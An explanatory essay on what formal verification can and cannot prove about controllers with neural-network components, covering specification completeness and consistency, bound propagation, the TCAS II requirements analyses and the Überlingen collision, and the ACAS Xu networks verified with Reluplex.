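# What formal verification can and cannot prove about autonomous controllers with learned components

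## Verifying a controller, and what changes when part of it is learned

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and the switching logic of control systems. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to controllers that contain neural networks, including some that steer cars in simulation and others that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each result depends on a particular mathematical description of the controller and its surroundings.

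A controller is the part of a system that decides what the vehicle does next. It takes sensor measurements of the vehicle's speed, position and surroundings and turns them into a command, which actuators such as a steering motor carry out. The vehicle moves, the sensors measure a slightly different situation, and the cycle repeats. Most autonomous machines have this structure, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

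Engineers can write a controller's decisions by hand. A decision table gives the action for each combination of conditions. A state machine defines a finite set of modes and the conditions for moving between them. Engineers can instead use a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Many vehicles combine the two, using a network to interpret the camera image and written rules to choose the manoeuvre.

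### What a proof covers

A test shows what the system does on one chosen input, while a proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) illustrates the difference with disturbances such as fog, whose strength varies continuously, so a test campaign can try only finitely many of the infinitely many possible strengths.

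The usual claim about a network, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, set it out, has the form

x ∈ X ⇒ π(x) ∈ Y

where π is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here X consists of the distances, angles and speeds that count as "directly ahead and approaching", and Y contains every piece of advice except "clear of conflict". Both sets are inequalities between numbers, and the network is a long formula. The proof is therefore a statement about a mathematical model, and it covers nothing outside X.

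X and Y together make a small specification, a precise statement of what a component must do. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the common pattern as assumption and guarantee, meaning that if certain conditions hold beforehand, certain others will hold afterwards. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it serves its purpose. A system proved to meet its specification can still fail to serve its purpose if someone wrote down the wrong requirement.

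The word "complete" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Specification completeness is a property of the requirements, and means that they prescribe a response to every possible combination of inputs. Suppose a table prescribes braking when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away and holding speed when it is more than 20 metres away. The table has no entry for exactly 20 metres, so it lacks specification completeness. Requirements are consistent if they never prescribe conflicting responses to the same combination of inputs. If another row forbids braking whenever a lorry is close behind, an obstacle at 10 metres with a lorry close behind triggers both rows, so the table is inconsistent.

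Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a property or finds a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. Soundness matters more for safety, because a sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Liu and colleagues allow a verifier to return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and a verifier that is sound but not complete will sometimes have to return "unknown".

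A toy network shows how that happens. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, each of its two hidden units copies x, and its output is the first unit minus the second, which is always 0. Bound propagation, a widely used technique, works layer by layer to compute a range that must contain the output. In its simplest form, it tracks each unit separately, so it only uses the fact that both lie between 0 and 1, which puts their difference between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.5. Cutting the input range into three equal pieces and repeating the calculation on each narrows the output range to between −1/3 and 1/3, which is enough.

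On a real network, the number of pieces can grow until the tool runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's scoring reflects the field's view that an unsound answer is much worse than no answer. A correct result earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150.

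### Four steps from a proof to a safe vehicle

The ACAS Xu requirement is an open-loop property, which specifies what outputs a component may produce for given inputs in a single execution. It does not establish whether the two aircraft miss each other, because that depends on how the aircraft respond to the advice and on what the network advises a few seconds later from the new positions. A closed-loop property describes the vehicle's motion over time while the controller repeatedly acts on it.

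To prove one, the engineer needs equations for the vehicle as well as for the controller. Let s be the vehicle's state, for example its position and speed, and let f(s, u) be the state that follows when the vehicle receives command u. The controller chooses u = π(s), so one turn of the loop is

g(s) = f(s, π(s)).

Repeatedly applying g to a set of starting states gives the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from there. The vehicle is safe if that set contains no collision. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading tools, notes that computing this set exactly is generally intractable when the vehicle's equations are nonlinear and the controller is a network. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. The excess from each step carries into the next, so the computed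 set can grow until it includes collisions the real system could never reach.

Any argument that a proof makes a vehicle safe has to cross four steps:

1. The specification is right, so that a system which satisfies it is in fact safe.
2. The component meets its specification.
3. The component and the vehicle together stay safe over time.
4. The model in the proof matches the world.

A medical example is small enough to show all four. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. Their specification is that the concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a limit, C. For the network alone they derived the condition

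c + k·π(c) ≤ C for every c ≤ C

where c is the concentration when a dose is due, π(c) is the dose, and k converts a dose into the highest concentration it will add. This is an open-loop property, and because the dose enters it only through multiplication by a constant, an automatic network verifier can check it. The closed-loop argument runs by induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due, the condition keeps it there until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies again. The guarantee holds for any number of doses, which step-by-step calculation of reachable sets could not have delivered.

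Even if both proofs are correct, the patient can still be harmed. The specification only rules out overdose, so a controller that never gives any drug satisfies it and leaves the patient untreated. The model also simplifies the body, treating it as one well-mixed volume that absorbs and clears the drug at fixed rates. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin exist, but they chose this one because it was easier to reason about, a common trade-off in this field.

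Even the model of the network is an idealisation, because verification algorithms commonly treat its arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds its results. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that engineers should verify the actual programs or show that the guarantee carries over to them. Rounding has already caused trouble in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could mark both correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input of every counterexample to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output broke its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result no longer counted against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in borderline cases can still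 depend on the software that executes the network.

Published work on vehicles tends to focus on one verification step at a time. Researchers checked the specification of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, by searching its decision tables for gaps and conflicts. Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concern a component, and studies of the same networks in simulated flight concern the closed loop. When a vehicle relies on cameras and drives on public roads, the hardest step is establishing that the model matches the world.

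### What a learned component changes

A reviewer can point to the row of a decision table that implements a requirement, but a neural network has no equivalent part. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds constants and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The smallest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues verified contains 5,152 units that perform these operations, and no single weight in it corresponds to "stay in the lane". In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan trace this difficulty to the design process, in which engineers decide how a network learns but not what it will learn.

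The standard table checks also stop being useful. A network returns exactly one output for every input of the right size, even an image of pure static, so it automatically passes the checks for missing and conflicting entries. The gaps are now in the training data. As the National Academies point out, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input.

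There are also too many possible inputs to check one by one. Two of the steering networks in *Testing Between the Test Cases* receive a small colour image of 84 by 28 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 7,056 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are 256 to the power 7,056 possible images, or about 10 to the power 16,992. A computer checking a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10 to the power 27.

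Bound propagation avoids the counting because it handles a whole set of images in one calculation, but somebody still has to describe the set. Nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, and the ones that matter are those a camera could record on the road. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. A common substitute is to take a real image and allow every pixel to vary by a small amount. Ghalan and colleagues object that a set wide enough to include a night-time version of a daytime image also includes images that no camera can form.

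Often nobody can write down the right output either. The National Academies' report gives the example of specifying "that there is a car in an image". Even requirements that sound simple can be hard to define, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes avoiding collisions with pedestrians among them. Researchers frequently prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to an input produce only small changes in the output. This requirement is precise but weak, because a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, and still does so when the pixels change slightly, satisfies it. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that robustness around individual images provides any clear assurance, since nobody can predict all the images a vehicle will encounter.

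Learning does not by itself prevent verification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to reproduce the tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Each network has only three or four inputs, and each input takes a few dozen values. One system has 40 networks with 53,792 input combinations each, and the other has nine with 4,053,465 each. The researchers compared the networks with the tables at all of these roughly 38.6 million points, taking the table entry as the correct answer. The results for those points therefore required no sampling or estimation, but the comparison did not establish how the networks behave between grid points.

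A hand-written image processor would fare worse. It would have to handle the same 10 to the power 16,992 images, and its programmer would have no better definition of a pedestrian. Both problems come from the task rather than from training. Khlaaf and Ryan make a similar point when they write that the available proof techniques suit well-specified systems, whether implemented in a conventional language such as C or by machine learning, but do not suit perception. Training does remove one advantage of hand-written code, which is that its intermediate steps have names and purposes a reviewer can follow.

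### Evidence from outside the proof

Engineers rely on other measures for what a proof does not cover. They first specify an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, airspace) in which the system is meant to work. This helps only if the vehicle can detect when it has left those conditions, and the National Academies warn that a detector built with machine learning will also make mistakes.

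A run-time monitor is a program that checks conditions while the system operates and reports or acts when a condition is not met. On some experimental aircraft, it can switch control to a simpler, verified backup controller.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Driverless-car companies use test results, driving records and engineering analysis as evidence, and they can also include a formal proof.

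Certification is a regulator's decision that a system meets the rules for its use. Papers on neural networks also call a network "certified" when its computed bound stays within a chosen limit, but Ghalan and colleagues caution that such a certificate is not approval for a vehicle to go on the road.

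## TCAS II: checking decision tables for gaps and conflicts

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, monitors the airspace around an airliner independently of air traffic control. When another aircraft comes close, it issues a traffic advisory so that the pilots can look out for it. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. TCAS II has no learned components. Engineers wrote all its rules by hand, and in the 1990s several groups of researchers checked large parts of them mechanically.

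### Requirements as tables

In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop TCAS II. The first standard, adopted in 1983, described the system in a mix of English and pseudocode, and engineers revised it extensively six times. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes how dissatisfaction with that document led to a new effort in 1990. A committee from industry and government began writing conventional requirements in English, while the researchers, then at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a formal specification as an experiment. The committee abandoned its own version and adopted the formal specification as the official requirements.

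The idea of writing requirements as tables was older. A 1979 requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft, introduced the method later called Software Cost Reduction (SCR). An SCR table lists the modes of a system and the events that move it from one mode to another. In a table for a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling, for example, the modes are the water pressure levels "too low", "permitted" and "high", and the first row specifies a change from "too low" to "permitted" when the pressure rises to a set threshold.

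Each SCR table defines a mathematical function, so it must give exactly one result for every input, and a program can check whether it does. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw ran such a program on the A-7 requirements in 1996 (*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*). It found missing cases and conflicting rules after two independent teams had already reviewed the document. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports at least 17 errors. It also notes that manually inspecting the tables for the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant cost millions of dollars.

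For TCAS II, Leveson and colleagues developed the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML). It describes the system as a state machine in which states can contain other states and several parts can run in parallel. One part, Own-Aircraft, represents the aircraft that carries the equipment. Another, Other-Aircraft, has up to 30 copies, one for each nearby aircraft, and classifies that aircraft as other traffic, proximate traffic, a potential threat or a threat. They estimated that the full machine has at least 10^40 states, but their diagrams show only about 100 and fit on five pages.

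An event triggers each transition between states, but the machine takes the transition only if a condition, called the guard, is true. The researchers first wrote the guards in formal logic. Their reviewers, who included pilots, airline representatives and equipment manufacturers, found this unreadable, and the researchers discovered mistakes in their own formulas. They replaced the formulas with "AND/OR tables". Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, give an example from an invented low-altitude alarm:

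| Condition | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is in state Low | T | T | T |
| Altitude is below 1,000 | T | · | · |
| Altitude is below 1,500 | · | T | · |
| Previous altitude was below 1,500 | · | T | · |
| The machine left state Mid at least 5 time units ago | · | · | T |

T means the condition must be true, and a dot means it does not matter. A column is true if all its entries hold, and the guard is true if at least one column is true. Some guards in TCAS II are far larger, because a row can refer to another table, which can refer to others.

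### Two formulas and a braking table

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson, in *Completeness and Consistency Analysis of State-Based Requirements* (1996), turned the search for gaps and conflicts into calculations on these guards. Suppose that an event can trigger n transitions out of a state, with guards G₁ to Gₙ. Writing ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the two conditions are:

- **Specification completeness:** G₁ ∨ G₂ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ is always true.
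- **Consistency:** Gᵢ ∧ Gⱼ is never true for two different transitions i and j.

If the first condition fails, some situation has no transition. If the second fails, some situation has two.

A small braking controller shows how the calculation works. It uses three conditions: the distance sensor is valid (V), an obstacle is nearer than 20 metres (N), and the car is travelling faster than 10 metres per second (F). It has four rules:

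1. If the sensor is valid and the obstacle is near, brake.
2. If the sensor is valid and the obstacle is not near, cruise.
3. If the sensor is invalid and the car is fast, slow down.
4. If the obstacle is near and the car is fast, steer around it.

Each rule sounds reasonable. Three conditions that are either true or false give eight combinations:

| Valid (V) | Near (N) | Fast (F) | Matching rules | Result |
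|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 and 4 | conflict: brake or steer |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | brake |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | cruise |
| yes | no | no | 2 | cruise |
| no | yes | yes | 3 and 4 | conflict: slow down or steer |
| no | yes | no | none | gap |
| no | no | yes | 3 | slow down |
| no | no | no | none | gap |

The formulas give the same answer without the list. With ¬ for "not", joining the four guards with "or" gives

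(V ∧ N) ∨ (V ∧ ¬N) ∨ (¬V ∧ F) ∨ (N ∧ F) = V ∨ F,

which is false exactly when the sensor is invalid and the car is slow. Of the six possible pairs of rules, only 1 and 4, and 3 and 4, can be true together. Twenty conditions would give more than a million combinations, so engineers use programs that manipulate the formulas.

One repair is to delete rule 4 and extend rule 3 to all speeds. The controller then slows down whenever the sensor is invalid. When the sensor is valid, it brakes if the obstacle is near and cruises otherwise. Every combination now has exactly one response. But the check would also have accepted a rule that filled the gap by accelerating whenever the sensor is invalid and the car is slow. The check detects that a response is missing, but the engineer has to know which response is right.

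### Checking TCAS II piece by piece

Heimdahl and Leveson could not list all 10⁴⁰ states, so they analysed the guards of each small group of transitions separately, then combined the results into conclusions about the larger machine. Roughly speaking, if every state has exactly one available transition whenever an event occurs, the machine always has exactly one next step. This can be checked without working out which states the machine can actually reach.

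Their analysis found real conflicts in an early version of the requirements. One concerned the sensitivity level, which determines how much airspace TCAS II protects around the aircraft. Under the same conditions, the rules allowed the system either to raise or to lower the level. Chan and colleagues later found the same conflicts by a different method and confirmed that a later version did not contain them.

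Decomposition also produces false alarms. As Chan and colleagues explain, two guards may overlap only in a state that the machine can never reach, and a local check cannot detect this. The original tool also treated each comparison as an independent true-or-false variable, so it could report a conflict that required an altitude to be above 10,050 and below 1,950 at the same time. More seriously, the tool compared only transitions with the same triggering event, so it missed real conflicts between transitions whose different events occur together.

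Checking for conflicts could produce a very large number of false alarms. In *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, Czerny and Heimdahl examined two transitions in version 6.04A of the TCAS II requirements, one that downgrades a nearby aircraft to "other traffic" and one that upgrades it to "threat". Their first analysis reported more than four million potential conflicts between the conditions for these transitions. All of them disappeared when the researchers added one missing fact. Whenever the input for "the other aircraft is reporting its altitude" is true, the state that records whether altitude reporting is working must be "yes". The tool had reported the conflicts because it treated the input and the state as unrelated.

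The same fact also helped a second tool, the theorem prover PVS, which can reason about arithmetic. PVS had run on the original guards for more than a day before the researchers stopped it. With the extra fact, it proved the guards consistent in about 45 seconds. The proof depends on that fact, so if an engineer adds a false fact, the tool can rule out a real conflict.

Czerny and Heimdahl also analysed 14 other pairs of guards. Five proved consistent immediately. The other nine each had between one and 46 reported conflicts left after both tools had run, and manual inspection seemed to confirm them. The maintainers of the specification disagreed because they read RSML as letting a transition out of a higher-level state override one out of a state inside it, so the two could never conflict. The researchers accepted that all nine pairs were consistent under this reading. A program built from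 the same tables using the researchers' original reading would have had a genuine conflict.

### What model checking could add

Heimdahl and Leveson's two formulas apply to any state machine. Chan and colleagues wanted to check requirements specific to collision avoidance, so they used model checking, which systematically explores the states a machine can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. When it finds one, it produces the sequence of steps that leads to that state.

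The researchers translated most of Own-Aircraft, a state machine that takes up about 30 percent of the 400-page specification, and included one other aircraft in the model. This reduced model had about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ possible states, of which at least 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ were reachable. The model checker could handle this many states because it represents large sets of them as compact formulas and processes a whole set at a time. Each check they reported took less than seven minutes on a workstation of the time.

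The method handles addition and comparison well but cannot efficiently represent the product of two variables, so Chan and colleagues allowed two TCAS II functions that multiply or divide to return any value. A safety property that holds for every possible return value also holds for the correct one, but a violation may be a false alarm.

Researchers checked two claims from TCAS II documentation. TCAS II should never tell pilots to descend when they are less than 1,000 feet above the ground, and it should never tell them to increase a descent below 1,450 feet. The 1,000-foot rule held, assuming Other-Aircraft obeyed certain constraints. The 1,450-foot rule failed because someone had typed ">" instead of "≤", so the system blocked the dangerous advisory for only one step.

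Another check revealed a fault that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed. TCAS II gives pilots an advisory and also displays a target rate of climb or descent. In the counterexample, the system advised a descent, then a faster descent, and then a climb, but the displayed target still called for a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The draft the researchers were using had passed the consistency check despite this fault because it had no conflicting transitions in Own-Aircraft.

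The researchers had to choose which properties to check, using published documents and their own knowledge of the system. They acknowledge that the right choice is often not obvious. They could not prove the property that matters most to passengers, that two aircraft will not collide if their pilots follow the advisories, because the specification did not describe in enough detail how pilots and aircraft behave. Adding this would have required equations for continuous motion, which the tools available in 1998 could not handle at this scale.

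### A table without gaps can still cause a crash

The repaired braking table has the same limitation. Suppose that the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour, and that its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 25² / (2 × 6) ≈ 52 metres.

The controller starts braking when the obstacle is 20 metres away, so the car hits it at nearly 20 metres per second. Even if the brakes respond instantly, the car can stop within 20 metres only at speeds below about 15.5 metres per second.

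An engineer could redefine "near" as closer than the car's current stopping distance plus a safety margin. This would make the car much safer, but the check would give the same result, because it treats "near" as a true-or-false variable and never uses its definition. If a wet road then halves the braking force, the stopping distance grows to 104 metres and the new definition is wrong too.

Leveson (2000) points out in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* that a machine that always has a transition available may still rest on unstated assumptions about its surroundings, and may lack a defined response to some conditions they can produce. Leveson's group compiled nearly 60 criteria for finding such omissions. One criterion requires a defined response when no input arrives within a given time. The repaired braking table has no such rule, so it does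 not specify what happens if the speed readings stop. Leveson considers absolute completeness unattainable for most specifications and aims instead for enough detail to tell acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

Now suppose that the car has no distance sensor, and a neural network supplies V and N from a camera image. V means that the image is usable, and N means that there is an obstacle within 20 metres. The proof about the table still holds without anyone inspecting the network, because the table has a response to all eight combinations. For the same reason, the proof provides no evidence that V and N are true. If the network misclassifies a white lorry as bright sky, it may report a usable image and no obstacle. The table then prescribes "cruise", and the car drives into the lorry even though it is following its specification.

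Controllers without learned components also act on inputs that may be wrong. Leveson and colleagues distinguished an aircraft's true position from the position TCAS II infers from its measurements. For example, the system estimates distance from the time a radio message takes to travel out and back. Engineers can analyse the errors in such a measurement and add a margin for them. They have no comparable physical model of when a network will fail to detect a lorry, so they have to estimate its error rate from test images, which may not resemble the roads where the network is used.

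The network also makes false alarms harder to dismiss. In the original braking table, one conflict arose when the sensor was invalid, the obstacle was near and the car was fast. If hand-written sensor code never reported an obstacle while the sensor was invalid, an engineer could remove this conflict by adding that fact to the analysis, as Czerny and Heimdahl did for altitude reporting. With a network, the engineer would have to prove that no image produces that combination. It would be simpler to add a line of ordinary code that sets N to false whenever V is false. That would rule out the combination but not make either value more accurate.

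### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS II, which had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and data stored by TCAS II.

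Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet. Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, began instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly. As its crew started down, TCAS II told them to climb and told the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the pilot in command replied that air traffic control was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS II, which then told them to descend faster and, eight seconds before impact, told the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, both still descending.

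The BFU identified two immediate causes: air traffic control gave its instruction late, and the Tupolev crew followed it against the TCAS II advisory. According to the investigators, the instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS II had not intervened. The air traffic controller did not know that it had, and a call from a third aircraft drowned out the Boeing crew's radio report of their descent.

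The conflict was therefore between TCAS II and a person on the ground whose instructions were not in any of its tables. The investigators also described the international rules for pilots as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". Heimdahl and Leveson had looked for faults of this kind, but these were in operating manuals and regulations. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU noted that the only procedure the design of TCAS II version 7 allowed after a resolution advisory was to follow it.

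TCAS II can reverse an advisory if the situation changes, and a reversal could have instructed the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev continued down. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a guide for pilots from the European air traffic organisation, explains that version 7.0 would not reverse an advisory if two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. This can happen when one crew follows its advisory and the other does the opposite, so both aircraft climb or both descend. EUROCONTROL lists the flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu in Japan.

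A rule that forbids reversals within 100 feet and allows them otherwise has no gap or conflict, because it prescribes exactly one response to every situation, but in this situation the response was wrong. The published analyses examined versions 6.00 and 6.04A, so their results can't be assumed to cover this rule. Version 7 was a major revision, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which has long tested the logic in simulation.

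A model checker might have exposed the problem if someone had used it to check whether TCAS II always reverses an advisory when the other aircraft keeps moving the wrong way. The danger was conceivable well before the accident, since Leveson and colleagues had used a pilot who does not follow an advisory as an example of a component not behaving as expected in 1992. Neither of the two table checks requires an engineer to consider such a pilot. Even the property that Chan and colleagues wished they could prove applies only when the pilots follow their advisories, which the Tupolev's crew did not do.

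Observations of real flights and simulations led to the repair. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that CP112E, a 2004 change to the reversal logic, was a response to European observations. It became part of version 7.1, which, according to the FAA's introductory booklet, improves reversals in "vertical chase situations", where both aircraft move in the same vertical direction. The new logic takes into account whether an aircraft is manoeuvring against its own advisory. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2012) gives the European deadlines as March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones, more than 13 years after the collision. Version 7.1 remains in service alongside its successor, ACAS X. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists the two as the only types of collision-avoidance system that European rules currently mandate.

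### Cheaper proofs and missing requirements

Proofs about software used to take so much work that few projects attempted them. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took experts 20 person-years. AI has greatly reduced the work required. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes proofs that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote for 123 software libraries.

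Gaps and conflicts in a table, like crashes caused by misuse of memory, are convenient targets for proofs because almost every program should avoid them, whatever its purpose. Heitmeyer and colleagues quote the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that reviewers at the Darlington nuclear plant spent too much time on such general properties, which distracted them from "more difficult, safety-relevant issues". Automated tools can do this checking instead. AI could probably also speed up some of the TCAS II researchers' other work, such as translating tables into a verifier's language and finding the missing facts behind false alarms.

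The requirement still has to be right, and Leveson attributes most accidents involving computers to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A proof that a program implements version 7.0 of TCAS II would prove that it does not reverse an advisory within 100 feet. An AI model could suggest a better rule, perhaps after reading accident reports or running thousands of simulated encounters. Whether that rule is safer depends on how pilots react to contradictory instructions, how quickly their aircraft respond, and how often a reversal would create a new danger. Engineers have to learn this from flights and experiments, because the program contains no information about it.

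For the car with the camera, AI could make it much easier to prove that the software running the network never crashes and performs every calculation correctly. But AI would not supply the missing definition of which images show an obstacle within 20 metres.

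## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a single neural network

Engineers wrote every rule of TCAS II by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they described how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out the advice. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. These networks became the standard test case for neural network verification because they are small enough to analyse and have a serious purpose.

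### How a computer fills in the table

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which chance and the current decision together determine what happens next. The model divides possible encounters into a grid of states, each a combination of distances, angles and speeds. For each state s and advisory a, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the aircraft will be in state s′ a moment later. The designers also set costs, with a very high one for a near collision and lower ones for alerts and changes of advice. A program then computes a score for every advisory in every state:

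Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The score is therefore the expected total cost of issuing advisory a now and the best advisories afterwards. The program starts from states where the encounter is over and works backwards. In flight, the equipment looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

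Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a turn advisory a penalty of 10. If the risk of collision is 3 percent without a turn and 0.5 percent with one, the expected penalties are 30 and 15, so the system advises a turn. If the risks are 1 percent and 0.2 percent, the expected penalties are 10 and 12, so it gives no advisory, even though a turn would be safer. Real designs penalize collisions far more heavily, but they make the same kind of trade-off.

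A table computed this way has a score for every advisory in every state, so it has none of the gaps that researchers looked for in TCAS II. If its advice is wrong, the cause is more likely to be the probabilities, the costs or the grid spacing.

### Forty-five networks instead of one table

The table for ACAS Xu took up more than two gigabytes, and its designers worried that certified aircraft computers could not spare that much memory. A neural network can approximate the same scores in far less space. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed 45 such networks, which they describe as an early prototype for the system.

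Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft, ρ
- the direction in which it lies, θ
- its heading relative to one's own, ψ
- one's own speed, v_own
- the other aircraft's speed, v_int
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude
- the previous advisory

The designers chose nine values for the time and combined them with the five possible previous advisories, which gives 45 combinations. Each combination has its own network, with the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has six layers of 50 units and produces five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. As in the table, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

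Each network contains 13,305 weights and constants. All 45 networks together have about 600,000, which fit into less than 2.5 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly a thousandth of the size of the table. However, the networks only approximate the table's scores at the grid points, and between those points their scores are whatever training happened to produce.

### Three of the ten properties

The 2017 study defined ten properties that the networks should satisfy. The three below show how varied they are. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

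| Property | In plain words | Inputs covered | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | ρ ≥ 55,947.7; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score |
| 3 | If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
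| 7 | If the aircraft will stay well separated in altitude for a long time, the network never advises a strong turn | Every input to one of the 45 networks | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |

In property 3, ψ close to π means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. A counterexample would be an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. Katz and colleagues also proved robustness around certain inputs.

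### Why the worst case is so bad

Each of the 300 units is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs relu(z) = max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit is active when z is positive, and outputs z, but inactive when z is negative, and outputs zero.

If the set of active units is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can determine whether that combination allows a counterexample. But 300 units can be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one at a time.

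No clever method is likely to avoid this difficulty on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a fast algorithm for all ReLU networks would also give a fast algorithm for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the condition "a or b or c", where each letter stands for 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression

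1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the letters is 1, and equals 0 otherwise. A network can compute such an expression for each of hundreds of conditions and add up the results. If the total can reach the number of conditions, some choice of letters satisfies all of them at once. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem.

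The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method to neural networks. It starts from trial values that may break some of the limits or ReLU relations and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into an active case and an inactive case only when repairs are not enough. Many units never need a split, which reduced the search enough to handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Those methods had been used on networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

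### Bounds and branches

Most of today's leading tools take a different route, which a network with two units can illustrate:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The output y is the distance of x from zero, so it never exceeds 1. The simplest form of bound propagation gives an upper bound of only 2, because it bounds the two units separately and each can output up to 1.

Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the roles are reversed and the bound is the same. The two halves cover the whole range, so the property holds everywhere. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound, stops if it proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem and tries again on each part.

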